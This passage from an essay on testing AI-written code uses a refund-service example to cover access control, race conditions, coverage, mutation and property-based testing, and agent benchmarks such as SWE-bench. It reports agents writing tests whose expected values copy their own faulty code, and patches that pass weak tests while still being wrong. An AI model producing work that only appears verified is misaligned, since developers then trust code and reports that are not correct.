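The test data can make the omission harder to notice. The smoke test for F5 had a single customer, so it could not check whether a customer could refund someone else's order. If *n* customers each have one order, there are *n* legitimate pairs of customer and order and *n*² − *n* forbidden ones, which is 9,900 for 100 customers. A second customer is enough to test the basic ownership rule.

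Tests that cover only the happy path give an agent no reason to add the ownership check, just as the C compiler's tests gave the agents that wrote it little reason to make it reject invalid code.

Automatic code scanners have trouble detecting missing permission checks too. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* explains that these faults have no fixed form in the code, because whether an access is a violation depends on the application's intended policy. The shop might want support staff to refund any customer's order, or parents to refund their children's. The same line of code could be correct for one shop and wrong for another, so someone has to state the policy before anyone can test it.

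### How often working code is insecure

Several benchmarks now run hidden security tests alongside functional ones. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SusVibes from 186 features of open-source Python projects that human programmers had once written with a vulnerability and later fixed. The researchers removed each feature and asked agents to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security.

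SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet solved the most tasks, producing working code for 57.0% of them. Its code was both working and secure for 11.8% of tasks, so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure. Across the 12 combinations of agent and model, the insecure share of working solutions ranged from about 59% to 86%.

These models are from 2025. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* has results for newer agents on SusVibes tasks. Endor Labs sells security software, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious, but Wu and colleagues found something similar on their benchmark, LSCBench. Its 450 tasks are based on 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages, and again they don't mention security. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure on 25.1% of tasks.

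| Benchmark | Agent or model | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working code that is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| SusVibes tasks, Endor Labs | Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 64% |
| SusVibes tasks, Endor Labs | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| LSCBench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% |
| LSCBench | GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
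| LSCBench, with security reminder | GPT-5.6-Sol | 87.6% | 46.2% | 47% |

In the two GPT-5.5 rows, the model produced working code far more often in Cursor than in Codex, but code that was both working and secure only slightly more often. Whatever Cursor did to pass more functional tests did little for security.

Access control was one of the weaker areas on LSCBench. Across its 24 access-control scenarios, 18.3% of all attempts both worked and were secure, compared with 34.3% for memory safety. Seven of the scenarios involved the same kind of weakness as F7, in which a user reaches someone else's data by changing an identifier. Wu and colleagues suggest that models add protections that are part of good coding, such as checking that an index is within an array, but rarely add those that depend on an unstated policy. On SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues report access-control results by type of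 application, but the groups appear too small to show much.

These rates would probably be lower for ordinary programming work. Both benchmarks consist of features that people had already got wrong, and on LSCBench some models reproduced the original vulnerable code from memory.

The rates also depend on which weaknesses the tests cover. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote correct and secure code 56.1% of the time on BaxBench, a benchmark of web services, and 68.6% with extra security guidance. But each BaxBench scenario has only one to four security tests, so a service can pass them all and still have other weaknesses.

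Asking for secure code helps. When Wu and colleagues added a sentence to the task asking for code without plausible vulnerabilities, the share of working and secure solutions rose by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points for three models, but by only 1.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Most solutions still failed, and the reminder helped very little on tasks that depended on knowing which data to withhold. A negative test gives the agent a more specific requirement, such as that Ana must not get Ben's refund. The agents in these studies couldn't run the security tests as they worked, so the results don't show how well they would have responded to such a test.

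### Applications already in use

Deng and colleagues avoided one of the benchmarks' problems by sampling their 200 applications at random from those that were publicly deployed. AI auditors produced four reports on each application. Another agent then tried to confirm the reported vulnerabilities, and two people reviewed those that remained. The researchers kept a vulnerability only if both reviewers judged it exploitable.

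In the study, 91% of the applications had at least one vulnerability. Broken access control was the largest category, with 339 vulnerabilities (28.6% of the total) across 64% of the applications. The study didn't include applications written by people for comparison, so it can't show whether agents do worse than human programmers.

In one application, the agent added a check for a valid key to a new group of routes but left 11 older handlers without it. A negative test on one of the new routes would have passed despite this gap. The refund service could have the same problem if a later change added a second way to request refunds, so the shop needs a negative test for each route that can move money.

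In the best-known case of missing permissions, Palmer and others discovered on March 20, 2025, that applications built with Lovable often lacked secure row-level security, the database feature that restricts which rows each user can read or change (Palmer, 2025, *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*). This was serious because the applications ran mostly in the user's browser and stored their data with outside services, so an attacker could bypass the application's pages and send requests straight to the database. Palmer adds in his technical entry, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), that the unprivileged public key was enough to gain access and that attackers could also write to some of the databases.

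*CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), rates the vulnerability critical, at 9.3 out of 10. *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), marks it as disputed because Lovable holds that each customer is responsible for protecting their application's data. In that objection, Lovable disputes who was responsible but doesn't deny that the data was exposed.

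The pages of an application with missing permissions can work correctly for every legitimate user, and a unit test with a mock database wouldn't expose the problem either. A negative test has to request a private record known to exist from the deployed database, using only the public key, and check that nothing comes back.

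## Subtle errors that pass the tests

A subtle error is a fault that causes wrong behaviour only for inputs, timings, loads or combinations of these that no test includes. Whether an error is subtle therefore depends on the tests as much as on the code. The approval test shown earlier catches F2 because it tries exactly $200.00, but a suite that checked only $50 and $500 would miss it.

### One amount, one moment

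The code behind F2 might differ from the correct version by a single character:

```python
def needs_approval(already_refunded, request):
    return already_refunded + request >= 20000    # should be >
```

If the first refund on an order can be anything from one cent to $500, there are 50,000 possible amounts, and this function is wrong for only one of them, $200.00. A test that drew 100 amounts at random would include it about once in 500 runs. A programmer who reads the rule and tests at the limit needs only one assertion. Customers may hit the fault more often than those odds suggest, because prices tend to be round numbers.

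F9 doesn't depend on the amount. Suppose the service handles a refund in three steps: it reads the refunds table to see what has already gone out, tells the payments service to pay, and records the refund. Two requests, A and B, then arrive together for the full price of an $80 order:

1. A reads the table and finds no refunds.
2. B reads the table and finds no refunds.
3. A pays $80.
4. B pays $80.
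5. Both record their refunds.

A test that waits for one answer before sending the next request can't produce this sequence, because A's record is already in the table when B reads it. A's three steps and B's three steps can interleave in 20 ways, and the shop pays twice in 18 of them. Such a test runs only the other two, in which one request finishes before the other starts.

The test has to send both requests without waiting:

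```python
def test_simultaneous_refunds():
    order = paid_order(owner="ben", amount=8000)
    with ThreadPoolExecutor() as pool:
        for _ in range(2):
            pool.submit(request_refund, order, amount=8000, logged_in_as="ben")
    assert refunded(order) == 8000
```

Even this test can pass by luck, because A may finish before B starts if the mock payments service answers instantly. The tester can make the mock wait half a second before it answers, so B almost always reads the table while A is still waiting. To fix the fault, the programmer has to combine the check and the reservation of the money into one indivisible step, for example by locking the order until the first request finishes.

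Unit tests can't explore such timings systematically, as Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) point out in *CONCUR*, a benchmark of 115 multithreaded Java tasks. They instead used a model checker to run each program through every possible order of its threads' steps. The number of orders grows quickly (three refund requests of three steps each can interleave in 1,680 ways), so they limited the number of threads and the depth of the search. They also left out tasks that involve databases. The two requests in F9 collide in a database table, so to check them this way, the shop would have to model that table, along with its rule about refunds.

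### What coverage measures

Teams often judge a test suite by its line coverage, which is the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. The body of `needs_approval` is one line, so any call at all brings its coverage to 100%:

```python
def test_needs_approval():
    needs_approval(already_refunded=0, request=20000)
```

This test runs the faulty line with the one request that triggers the fault, but it passes because it asserts nothing about the answer. Branch coverage is stricter and requires every decision in the code to come out both ways. Tests at $50 and $500 meet this requirement but still miss F2. Low coverage is a useful warning because tests can't detect a fault in a line that never runs, but high coverage doesn't show that the tests would detect a fault.

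Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured how often tests trigger faults and how often they detect them. In their terms, a test triggers a fault if the faulty program gives a different output from a correct one, and detects it if the test also flags that output as wrong. They collected 6,066 faulty programs written by five language models, had a model write tests for them, and assembled those tests into suites with the highest coverage available. The suites chosen for line coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults on average, and those chosen for branch coverage triggered 38.9%, but both detected only about 1% to 2%. Tests often triggered a fault but still passed, largely because the model that wrote them had seen the faulty code and based its expected values on it.

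Hamidi and colleagues made the task hard on purpose. They discarded about 59% of the faulty programs because almost any test would expose them, then kept only the hardest one for each task and model. The models were small, such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Tests would catch a much higher share of all AI-written faults, but an agent would probably have found and repaired the easy ones already.

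Researchers have long doubted that coverage is a good measure of human-written tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found no strong link between coverage and a suite's effectiveness after controlling for the number of tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, repeated the analysis with 101,123 tests that 11 language models wrote for Java code with known bugs. When the models saw the corrected code, those whose tests covered more branches tended to catch more of the bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across models (1 would be perfect). Among suites by the same model, the correlation was usually below 0.2. When the models saw the buggy code, the correlation was weak in every comparison. Coverage may therefore help a team choose a model, but it is a poor guide to whether a suite will expose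 a fault in code the agent has just written.

### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation testing measures detection more directly. It works like this:

1. Run the test suite on the program and confirm that every test passes.
2. Make a copy of the program with one small fault in it, such as `+` changed to `-`. This copy is called a mutant.
3. Run the suite on the mutant. If a test fails, the suite has killed the mutant. Otherwise the mutant survives.
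4. Repeat with many other mutants.
5. Divide the number of killed mutants by the number of mutants that change the program's behaviour. The result is the mutation score.

The table applies this to the correct approval rule, `already_refunded + request > 20000`. The first suite tests requests of $50 and $500 on an order with no earlier refunds. The second adds tests at $200.00 and $200.01.

| Mutant | First suite | Second suite |
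|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `<` | killed | killed |
| `+` becomes `-` | killed | killed |
| `>` becomes `>=` (F2) | survives | killed |
| `20000` becomes `20001` | survives | killed |
| `already_refunded +` disappears (F8) | survives | survives |

Both suites have full line and branch coverage, but the first has a mutation score of 40% and the second 80%. To kill the last mutant, the second suite needs a test with an earlier refund, such as a second $150 refund on the same order.

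Some mutants don't belong in the calculation because they don't change what the function does. Replacing `> 20000` with `>= 20001`, for example, has no effect because amounts are whole cents. Tests can't kill these equivalent mutants, and no program can recognise all of them.

If the agent has already written F2, the original contains `>=` and the mutant with `>` is the correct version. If the tests use only $50 and $500, that mutant survives, which shows that no test distinguishes the two versions. The developer still has to look up the shop's rule to find out which is right. Mutation testing helps less with F9, because a tool can delete an existing lock and check whether any test fails, but it can't do this if the agent never wrote one.

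*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system that uses surviving mutants to decide which tests to write. Given a description of a concern, in this case past privacy faults, a language model rewrites a class so that it contains a similar fault. ACH keeps the mutant only if it builds and passes all the existing tests, then uses the model to check whether the change affects behaviour. Finally, the model writes a test that passes on the original class and fails on the mutant.

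ACH produced 4,660 mutants that it classified as real changes, and 571 new tests, from 10,795 classes in Meta's Android apps. Of those tests, 277 added no line coverage. A team that accepted only tests that raised coverage would have discarded nearly half, although each caught a planted fault that every existing test had missed. Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. In 93 of the 381 mutants that Foster and colleagues checked by hand, the model, Llama 3.1 70B, had added a misleading comment, such as one announcing a bug, and left the code unchanged.

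ACH's tests guard against future mistakes, so they have to pass on the current code. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that are meant to fail on a proposed change. In one version, a model infers what the change is for, lists ways the change could go wrong, and plants those faults in the old code. It then writes tests that catch the faults and runs those tests on the new code. Such a test could catch F2 if an agent introduced it while rewriting an approval rule that used to work.

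Many changes in behaviour are intentional, however, so a failing test may only show that the change worked as intended. Becker and colleagues asked engineers about 41 suspicious failures. Eight were confirmed bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures in production. The engineers said they could dismiss an intended change in only a few minutes, so finding about one real bug in every five failures is worth the time.

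A high mutation score doesn't prove that a suite is good either. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports scores of about 89% on two Java benchmarks after a model repeatedly received the surviving mutants. But when Hamidi and colleagues chose suites by mutation score, the suites triggered 32.2% of the faults and again detected only 1% to 2%. They suspect that language models' mistakes differ from the small slips that mutation tools imitate. Expected values copied from faulty code probably also contribute, since killing a mutant of a faulty program only shows that the mutant behaves differently from that program.

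### Testing a rule with generated inputs

Property-based testing, the method Schemathesis uses to check a service against its specification, also works for rules that the test's author writes. For the rule that refunds never exceed the payment, a test using Hypothesis, a Python library, might look like this:

```python
@given(paid=integers(1, 100_000), requests=lists(integers(1, 100_000)))
def test_refunds_never_exceed_payment(paid, requests):
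    order = paid_order(owner="ben", amount=paid)
    for amount in requests:
        request_refund(order, amount, logged_in_as="ben")
    assert refunded(order) <= paid
```

Hypothesis generates a payment and a list of refund requests, runs the test, and repeats with new values. When it finds a failure, it looks for a simpler one. For F1, it might report a customer who paid one cent and got two cents back. The same test would catch the incomplete repair of F1 that allowed two $30 refunds on a $50 order, even if the author had never thought of splitting a refund.

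The author doesn't have to work out an expected total for each case, but a faulty service can still satisfy the rule. A service with F4 would pass this test, just as it would pass a contract with the same rule. A service that refused every refund would also pass the test. The test misses F9 because it sends requests one at a time, and it misses F2 because it doesn't check approval. A second property about approval would catch F2 only if the tool generated an order whose refunds total exactly $200.00, so the author should tell the tool to generate some amounts close to the limit.

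Agents can also write these tests. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent that infers rules from a program's code and documentation, tests them with generated inputs, and reports the failures it classifies as real. They ran it on 100 popular Python packages and judged 56% of the reports they reviewed to be valid bugs. Developers accepted three of the agent's patches, and the affected projects included the numerical library NumPy. According to *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), the 56% comes from 28 of 50 reports, sampled from the 80% that a model had ranked highest. The rate for all 984 reports is probably lower.

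That study started from unknown bugs, so it can't show how many the agent missed. *PBT-Bench* (2026) planted faults in 40 Python libraries, choosing faults that the libraries' own tests would miss. The best agent found 83% of them. Depending on the model, a prompt for property-based testing lowered the share of faults found by as much as 8 percentage points or raised it by as much as 42.

### What 300 passes support

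Generated tests can pass hundreds of times, and it's natural to ask what that implies about the failure rate in real use. Suppose the service handles a fraction *p* of its real requests wrongly. If a tester draws *n* requests at random from that use, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

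(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a service passes 300 tests with no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is under 1%, because a service that failed on 1% of requests would pass all 300 only about 4.9% of the time. The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of passes, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To support a claim of under one failure in 10,000, the tester would need 30,000 passes with no failures.

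For a shop that makes 50,000 refunds a year, an error rate under 1% could still mean almost 500 wrong refunds a year. F2 could easily be among the remaining faults. If one refund in 2,000 brings an order's total to exactly $200.00, a random sample of 300 refunds has an 86% chance of including no such refund and so missing F2.

The bound holds only if the sample comes from real use and the tests judge every result correctly. Hand-picked tests don't meet the first condition, whether a programmer or agent writes 300 tests of ordinary refunds or covers every limit in the shop's rules. Random inputs from Hypothesis don't meet it either, because they aren't distributed like customers' refunds. Even a random sample of recorded requests gives no evidence about F9 if the tester replays them one at a time, because timing is part of real use.

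Random samples are useful for estimating how often a service fails, but one well-chosen test at $200.00 is more useful than 300 random samples for finding F2.

### Patches that had already passed

To measure how many wrong programs pass ordinary tests, researchers have added stronger tests to SWE-bench, a benchmark on which agents repair real software. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) describes SWE-bench as 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, including a 300-task subset, Lite, and a 500-task subset, Verified, which OpenAI had developers check. The agent receives a description of the problem and the project's code. Its patch (a set of edits) counts as correct if it passes the tests from the project developers' own fix and doesn't break tests that passed before.

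In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests and ran them on both the developers' fixes and the agents' patches. Two of the researchers reviewed by hand the cases where the results differed. They found insufficient tests for 23 tasks in Lite and 26 in Verified. On those tasks, 599 patches had passed in Lite and 584 in Verified. The new tests showed that 28.4% of the Lite patches and 15.7% of the Verified patches were wrong. These aren't error rates for the whole benchmark, because they cover only the tasks with insufficient tests.

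In one of these tasks, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing values. The original test removed values from both *x* and *y*. One agent's patch passed that test but stopped with an error when only *x* had a missing value.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, March 2026) takes a much more aggressive approach. In the first stage, a language model writes tests from the problem description and the developers' fix. The system then traces which lines the fix affects and adds tests for any that no test has run. In the second stage, a model writes plausible but wrong versions of the fix, and the system adds tests to reject those that still pass.

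The researchers applied this to 11,041 patches that had passed Verified, all from the 30 leading agents, and the new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%). The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The first batch of tests exposed wrong patches on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for uncovered lines raised this only to 198, while the second stage, which looked for wrong versions that the tests accepted, raised it to 251.

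Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. On 53 tasks, SWE-ABS wrote tests that required details of the developers' fix that a correct patch need not share. The researchers corrected these tests by hand. Had they excluded those tasks instead, the tests would still have rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2%. The researchers also classified 100 rejected patches, finding 47 logic errors and 35 incomplete fixes. Only seven were boundary or off-by-one errors, so faults like F2 seem to be a small part of the problem.

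*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an incomplete fix. Task django-11276 required changing how the function `escape` writes special characters on a web page. Another function, `urlize`, which turns web addresses into links, has to convert those characters back. The developers updated both functions, but the agent Trae updated only `escape`. Its patch passed because the tests checked only the output of `escape`.

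Li and colleagues found the gap by altering the `urlize` part of the developers' fix and seeing that every test still passed. They then had a model write a test that sent text through both functions and checked the final link, which Trae's patch got wrong. They repeated this process across Verified, and on 385 of the 500 tasks (77%) they found at least one altered fix that passed all the tests. In a sample of 77 such tasks, 43 had tests with too few inputs, 15 had tests that skipped a path the fix had changed, and 13 had assertions that were too weak. The other six depended on conditions on the machine that the tests didn't reproduce, such as a password already being set.

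The new tests lowered the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. Li and colleagues checked 66 of the rejected patches by hand and found only one doubtful rejection.

How far a score drops depends heavily on who writes the extra tests. The submission whose score SWE-ABS cut from 78.8% to 62.2% scored 77.8% with UTBoost's tests and 72.4% with those from *Probe to Generate*. Part of the difference may come from how strictly each team filtered its tests, but each team's tests also missed wrong patches that another's caught. When Li and colleagues reran UTBoost's method on the same ten agents, it rejected 129 patches and their own method rejected 329, with only 14 in common.

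## Misread intent

Misread intent is a fault in which the code does what its author thought the request meant, but the requester wanted something else. Someone who knows what the program should do can write a test to expose any subtle error, but more testing helps much less when the author of the tests has misunderstood the request.

In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm described verification as answering the question "Are we building the product right?" and validation as answering "Are we building the right product?" A test suite is mainly for verification, because it compares the program's output with expected values someone has already chosen. It helps with validation only if those values come from someone who knows what the shop wants.

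### Two refunds of $150

The shop's approval rule covers the total of all refunds on an order. Suppose the developer shortens it in her prompt to "Refunds over $200 need a supervisor's approval." That sentence could also describe a limit on each request, and the agent takes it that way:

```python
def needs_approval(already_refunded, request):
    return request > 20000
```

F8 lets two $150 refunds on one order avoid approval. On a $1,000 order, five $200 refunds would return all the money without anyone's approval.

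An agent that reads the rule this way may well write a test that includes an earlier refund, to confirm that it makes no difference:

```python
def test_limit_applies_to_each_request():
    assert needs_approval(already_refunded=15000, request=15000) is False
```

These inputs can expose F8, but the expected value is wrong, so the faulty function passes and a correct one fails. If a developer later noticed the fault and told an agent to fix it, this test would fail after the repair, and the agent might put the fault back.

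Measuring line coverage or mutation score doesn't help. The test already runs every line of the function. If a mutation tool happened to change `request` to `already_refunded + request`, it would produce the correct function, but the test would kill that mutant and the suite's mutation score would rise.

Contract and smoke tests don't help either. In a contract test, both refunds are valid messages with an order number and an amount. A smoke test normally requests only one refund. A tester could send two to the deployed system, but she would still have to decide whether the second should wait for a supervisor. If she has misread the rule as the agent did, she will expect the second refund to go straight through, and testing in a more realistic environment won't correct that expectation.

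Code and tests are most likely to share a misreading when one agent writes both, but a separate tester who works from the same shortened sentence can make the same mistake.

### When tests and requests disagree

Even when people write both the request and the tests, the two may not match. In SWE-bench, for example, a user usually wrote the request, while the developer who fixed the problem wrote the tests, which the agent can't see.

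OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems, out of SWE-bench Verified's 500, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, the tests checked functions that the description never mentioned. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

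One of the overly strict tests comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted pyreverse, pylint's tool for drawing class diagrams, to read type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds) and produce output such as `a : String`. The developer who made the change put part of it in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. If an agent produces the right diagrams but gives the function a different name, the test file stops with an import error before checking any diagrams.

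SymPy, a mathematics library, provides an example of unrequested functions. The description says that `nthroot_mod`, which solves equations in modular arithmetic, misses the root 0 in certain cases. The developer's pull request fixed that fault and two others, and its tests cover all three. According to OpenAI, models often fixed the described fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

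The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that a model had trouble with, and flawed tests are one cause of such trouble. The audit found flaws in 82 of 138 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. It didn't cover the other 362, which may also have flaws. The 82 flawed problems remained even though OpenAI had three experts review each problem in 2024 to remove flaws of this kind. If careful reviewers missed that many, a developer who skims an agent's tests will probably miss some too.

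Some models passed the flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. Its success on that task is evidence of memory, and only weak evidence that it can work out what a person wants.

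OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice after its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Investigator agents then reviewed them, with a researcher making the final judgment, and classified 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). A separate group of engineers, five to a task, classified 249 as broken (34.1%).

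This audit found that some tests were too strict and some prompts left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced, so correct code could fail. Other prompts pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Some tests covered too little of the requested feature, so incomplete code could pass. The engineers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

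*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, separately audits the whole set and judges 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. That range excludes tasks whose tests accept incomplete work, so it is reasonably consistent with OpenAI's figure.

OpenAI traces the mismatch to the way open-source projects work. People wrote these descriptions and pull requests for one another, often during long discussions, and they wrote the tests to check one particular change. An agent that receives only the opening description misses whatever people settled later. A developer creates the same problem when she agrees on a rule with her manager and then leaves it out of the prompt.

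In ordinary work, the agent can usually read the tests, so some of these flaws matter less. It would see that pylint's tests import `get_annotation` and use that name. A wrong expected value, like the one in the refund test, would still mislead it.

Test authors can look for both kinds of error before an agent starts. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a check required for each task in its benchmark. The task's author first acts as a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to pass the tests with a deliberately wrong solution. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and checks that it passes. For the approval rule, a programmer could try a function that ignores earlier refunds. This would show whether the tests catch F8, but only if the programmer knows that the function is wrong.

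Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that benchmarks should publish the hidden requirements that their tests assume. A shop could similarly have the agent list, in plain language, every rule its tests enforce that the request didn't state. A manager would easily spot "The limit applies to each request separately" in such a list.

### What maintainers would merge

A more direct way to find out whether code is what people wanted is to show it to the project's maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and said whether they would merge each one or request changes. The pull requests came from five models and covered 95 problems. Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest,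 all projects in SWE-bench Verified.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that these projects had merged years before and accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's solutions to 34% of the problems, its adjusted rate is 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the models' test pass rates. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and that the maintainers would have merged solutions to about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

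The maintainers didn't know who had written each change, though METR concedes that they could sometimes have guessed. Hiding this was sensible, because people may trust AI-written changes less. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which 79.5% of respondents would accept added tests from a human without further explanation once the change had passed the automated checks, compared with 61.5% for AI-written tests.

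METR asked for the main reason for each rejection. "Code quality" covered wordy code and code that ignored the project's standards. "Breaks other code" meant the change damaged something unrelated to the problem. "Core functionality" meant the change had bugs or did not resolve the problem, even though it had passed the tests.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests and failed on core functionality. Claude 4 Opus had barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

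Only some of these rejections are evidence of misread intent as defined here. A refund service with clumsy variable names can still require approval when it should. Maintainers want readable code, but that is a standing preference, and a team can write much of it down once for every task. The core functionality category comes closest to misread intent, but it also includes bugs unrelated to how the agent understood the request. The 24-point gap is therefore too broad to estimate how often agents misread what people want.

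Whether a change is judged mergeable also depends on who reviews it. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, and Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer reviewing changes. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted, so two people who know a project well can evidently want different things from the same change. Even so, they rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

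METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 such changes covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution. Reviewers in OpenAI's audit found far more tests that could reject valid solutions. These findings can both be true, because OpenAI selected problems that its model struggled with and asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR looked at solutions that agents had actually written. But METR didn't choose its 31 changes at random, so its assumption may have made the gap look somewhat too large.

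METR doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and revises, and METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems. The maintainers worked without the projects' usual automated checks. The newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025 and is now several generations old.

Maintainers can misjudge a change even when they know exactly what they want from it, so a merge does not prove that the change is right. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make programs faster. Of 30 fixes that maintainers had merged, nine gave no significant improvement or made the program slower. Nearly half of the merged fixes changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached.

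### Newer models

FrontierCode tests newer models against maintainers' standards without having a maintainer review each result. Its developer, Cognition, sells a coding agent called Devin. Lu and colleagues had maintainers of 36 open-source projects write the tasks and turn their judgment into grading criteria, which took more than 40 hours per task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, so the agent has to infer more. Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed them, and a solution that fails any of these scores zero.

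One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings, and says to use it for every warning in the program. Some warnings run over several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go there. The maintainer made this a blocker. The instruction to use the function "in every instance" arguably covered the later lines, but the agent's reading is understandable.

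Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and stricter criteria than the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on the earlier benchmark. These are weighted scores, not merge rates, so they can't show whether METR's gap has narrowed. Cognition reports from its experience with its agent Devin that models still struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints. Because Cognition sells Devin, it has little reason to exaggerate these problems, although it does have an interest in promoting its own benchmark.

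Researchers from Alibaba and several Asian universities looked for signs of user frustration in 37,463 requests from real coding sessions, according to a November 2026 article on the news site Arab48. They picked out cases where the user had to rephrase a request repeatedly, kept adding instructions or undid the agent's edits by hand, and turned these into 273 tasks with 2,331 hidden criteria, about 8.5 per task. GPT-6 Astra met 69.9% of the criteria on average, but met every criterion on only 26.4% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 met 66.1% on average and every criterion on 18.3% of the tasks.

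The researchers chose requests that had already gone wrong, so the failure rate in everyday work should be much lower. Some of the failures must also come from limited skill, since an agent can understand a request perfectly and still make mistakes in carrying it out. The difference between the two scores still matters for the refund service. An agent that meets nearly every requirement but applies the $200 limit to each request separately has built a service that pays out money without approval.

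### Asking before the code exists

Tests can also help reveal intent if the right person sees the expected values before the agent relies on them. A manager probably won't read `needs_approval`, but she can easily answer a concrete question, such as "A customer has already had $150 back on an order and now asks for another $150. Does a supervisor have to approve it?" If she says yes, her answer rules out F8 before the agent writes any code.

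An agent could find such questions methodically:

1. It writes down several readings of the request, or several short versions of the function.
2. It searches for a case in which they give different results.
3. It describes that case in plain words and asks the person what should happen.
4. It discards every version that gives a different answer from hers, and repeats the search with the rest.
5. It saves each case as a test, with her answer as the expected value.

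The choice of case matters a lot. Suppose the agent considers three readings of "Refunds over $200 need a supervisor's approval," with the limit applying to each request, each order or each customer.

| Case | Per request | Per order | Per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refund of $250 | approval | approval | approval |
| Two refunds of $150 on one order | no approval | approval | approval |
| One refund of $150 on each of a customer's two orders | no approval | no approval | approval |

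The $250 refund is the most obvious example, but it can't distinguish the three readings because the answer is the same under all of them. The other two cases can distinguish them. If the manager says that the two refunds on one order need approval and the refunds on separate orders don't, only the per-order reading is left. In general, *k* yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ readings, so three answers could be enough for eight readings if the agent chose its cases well.

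The manager's answer then becomes a test:
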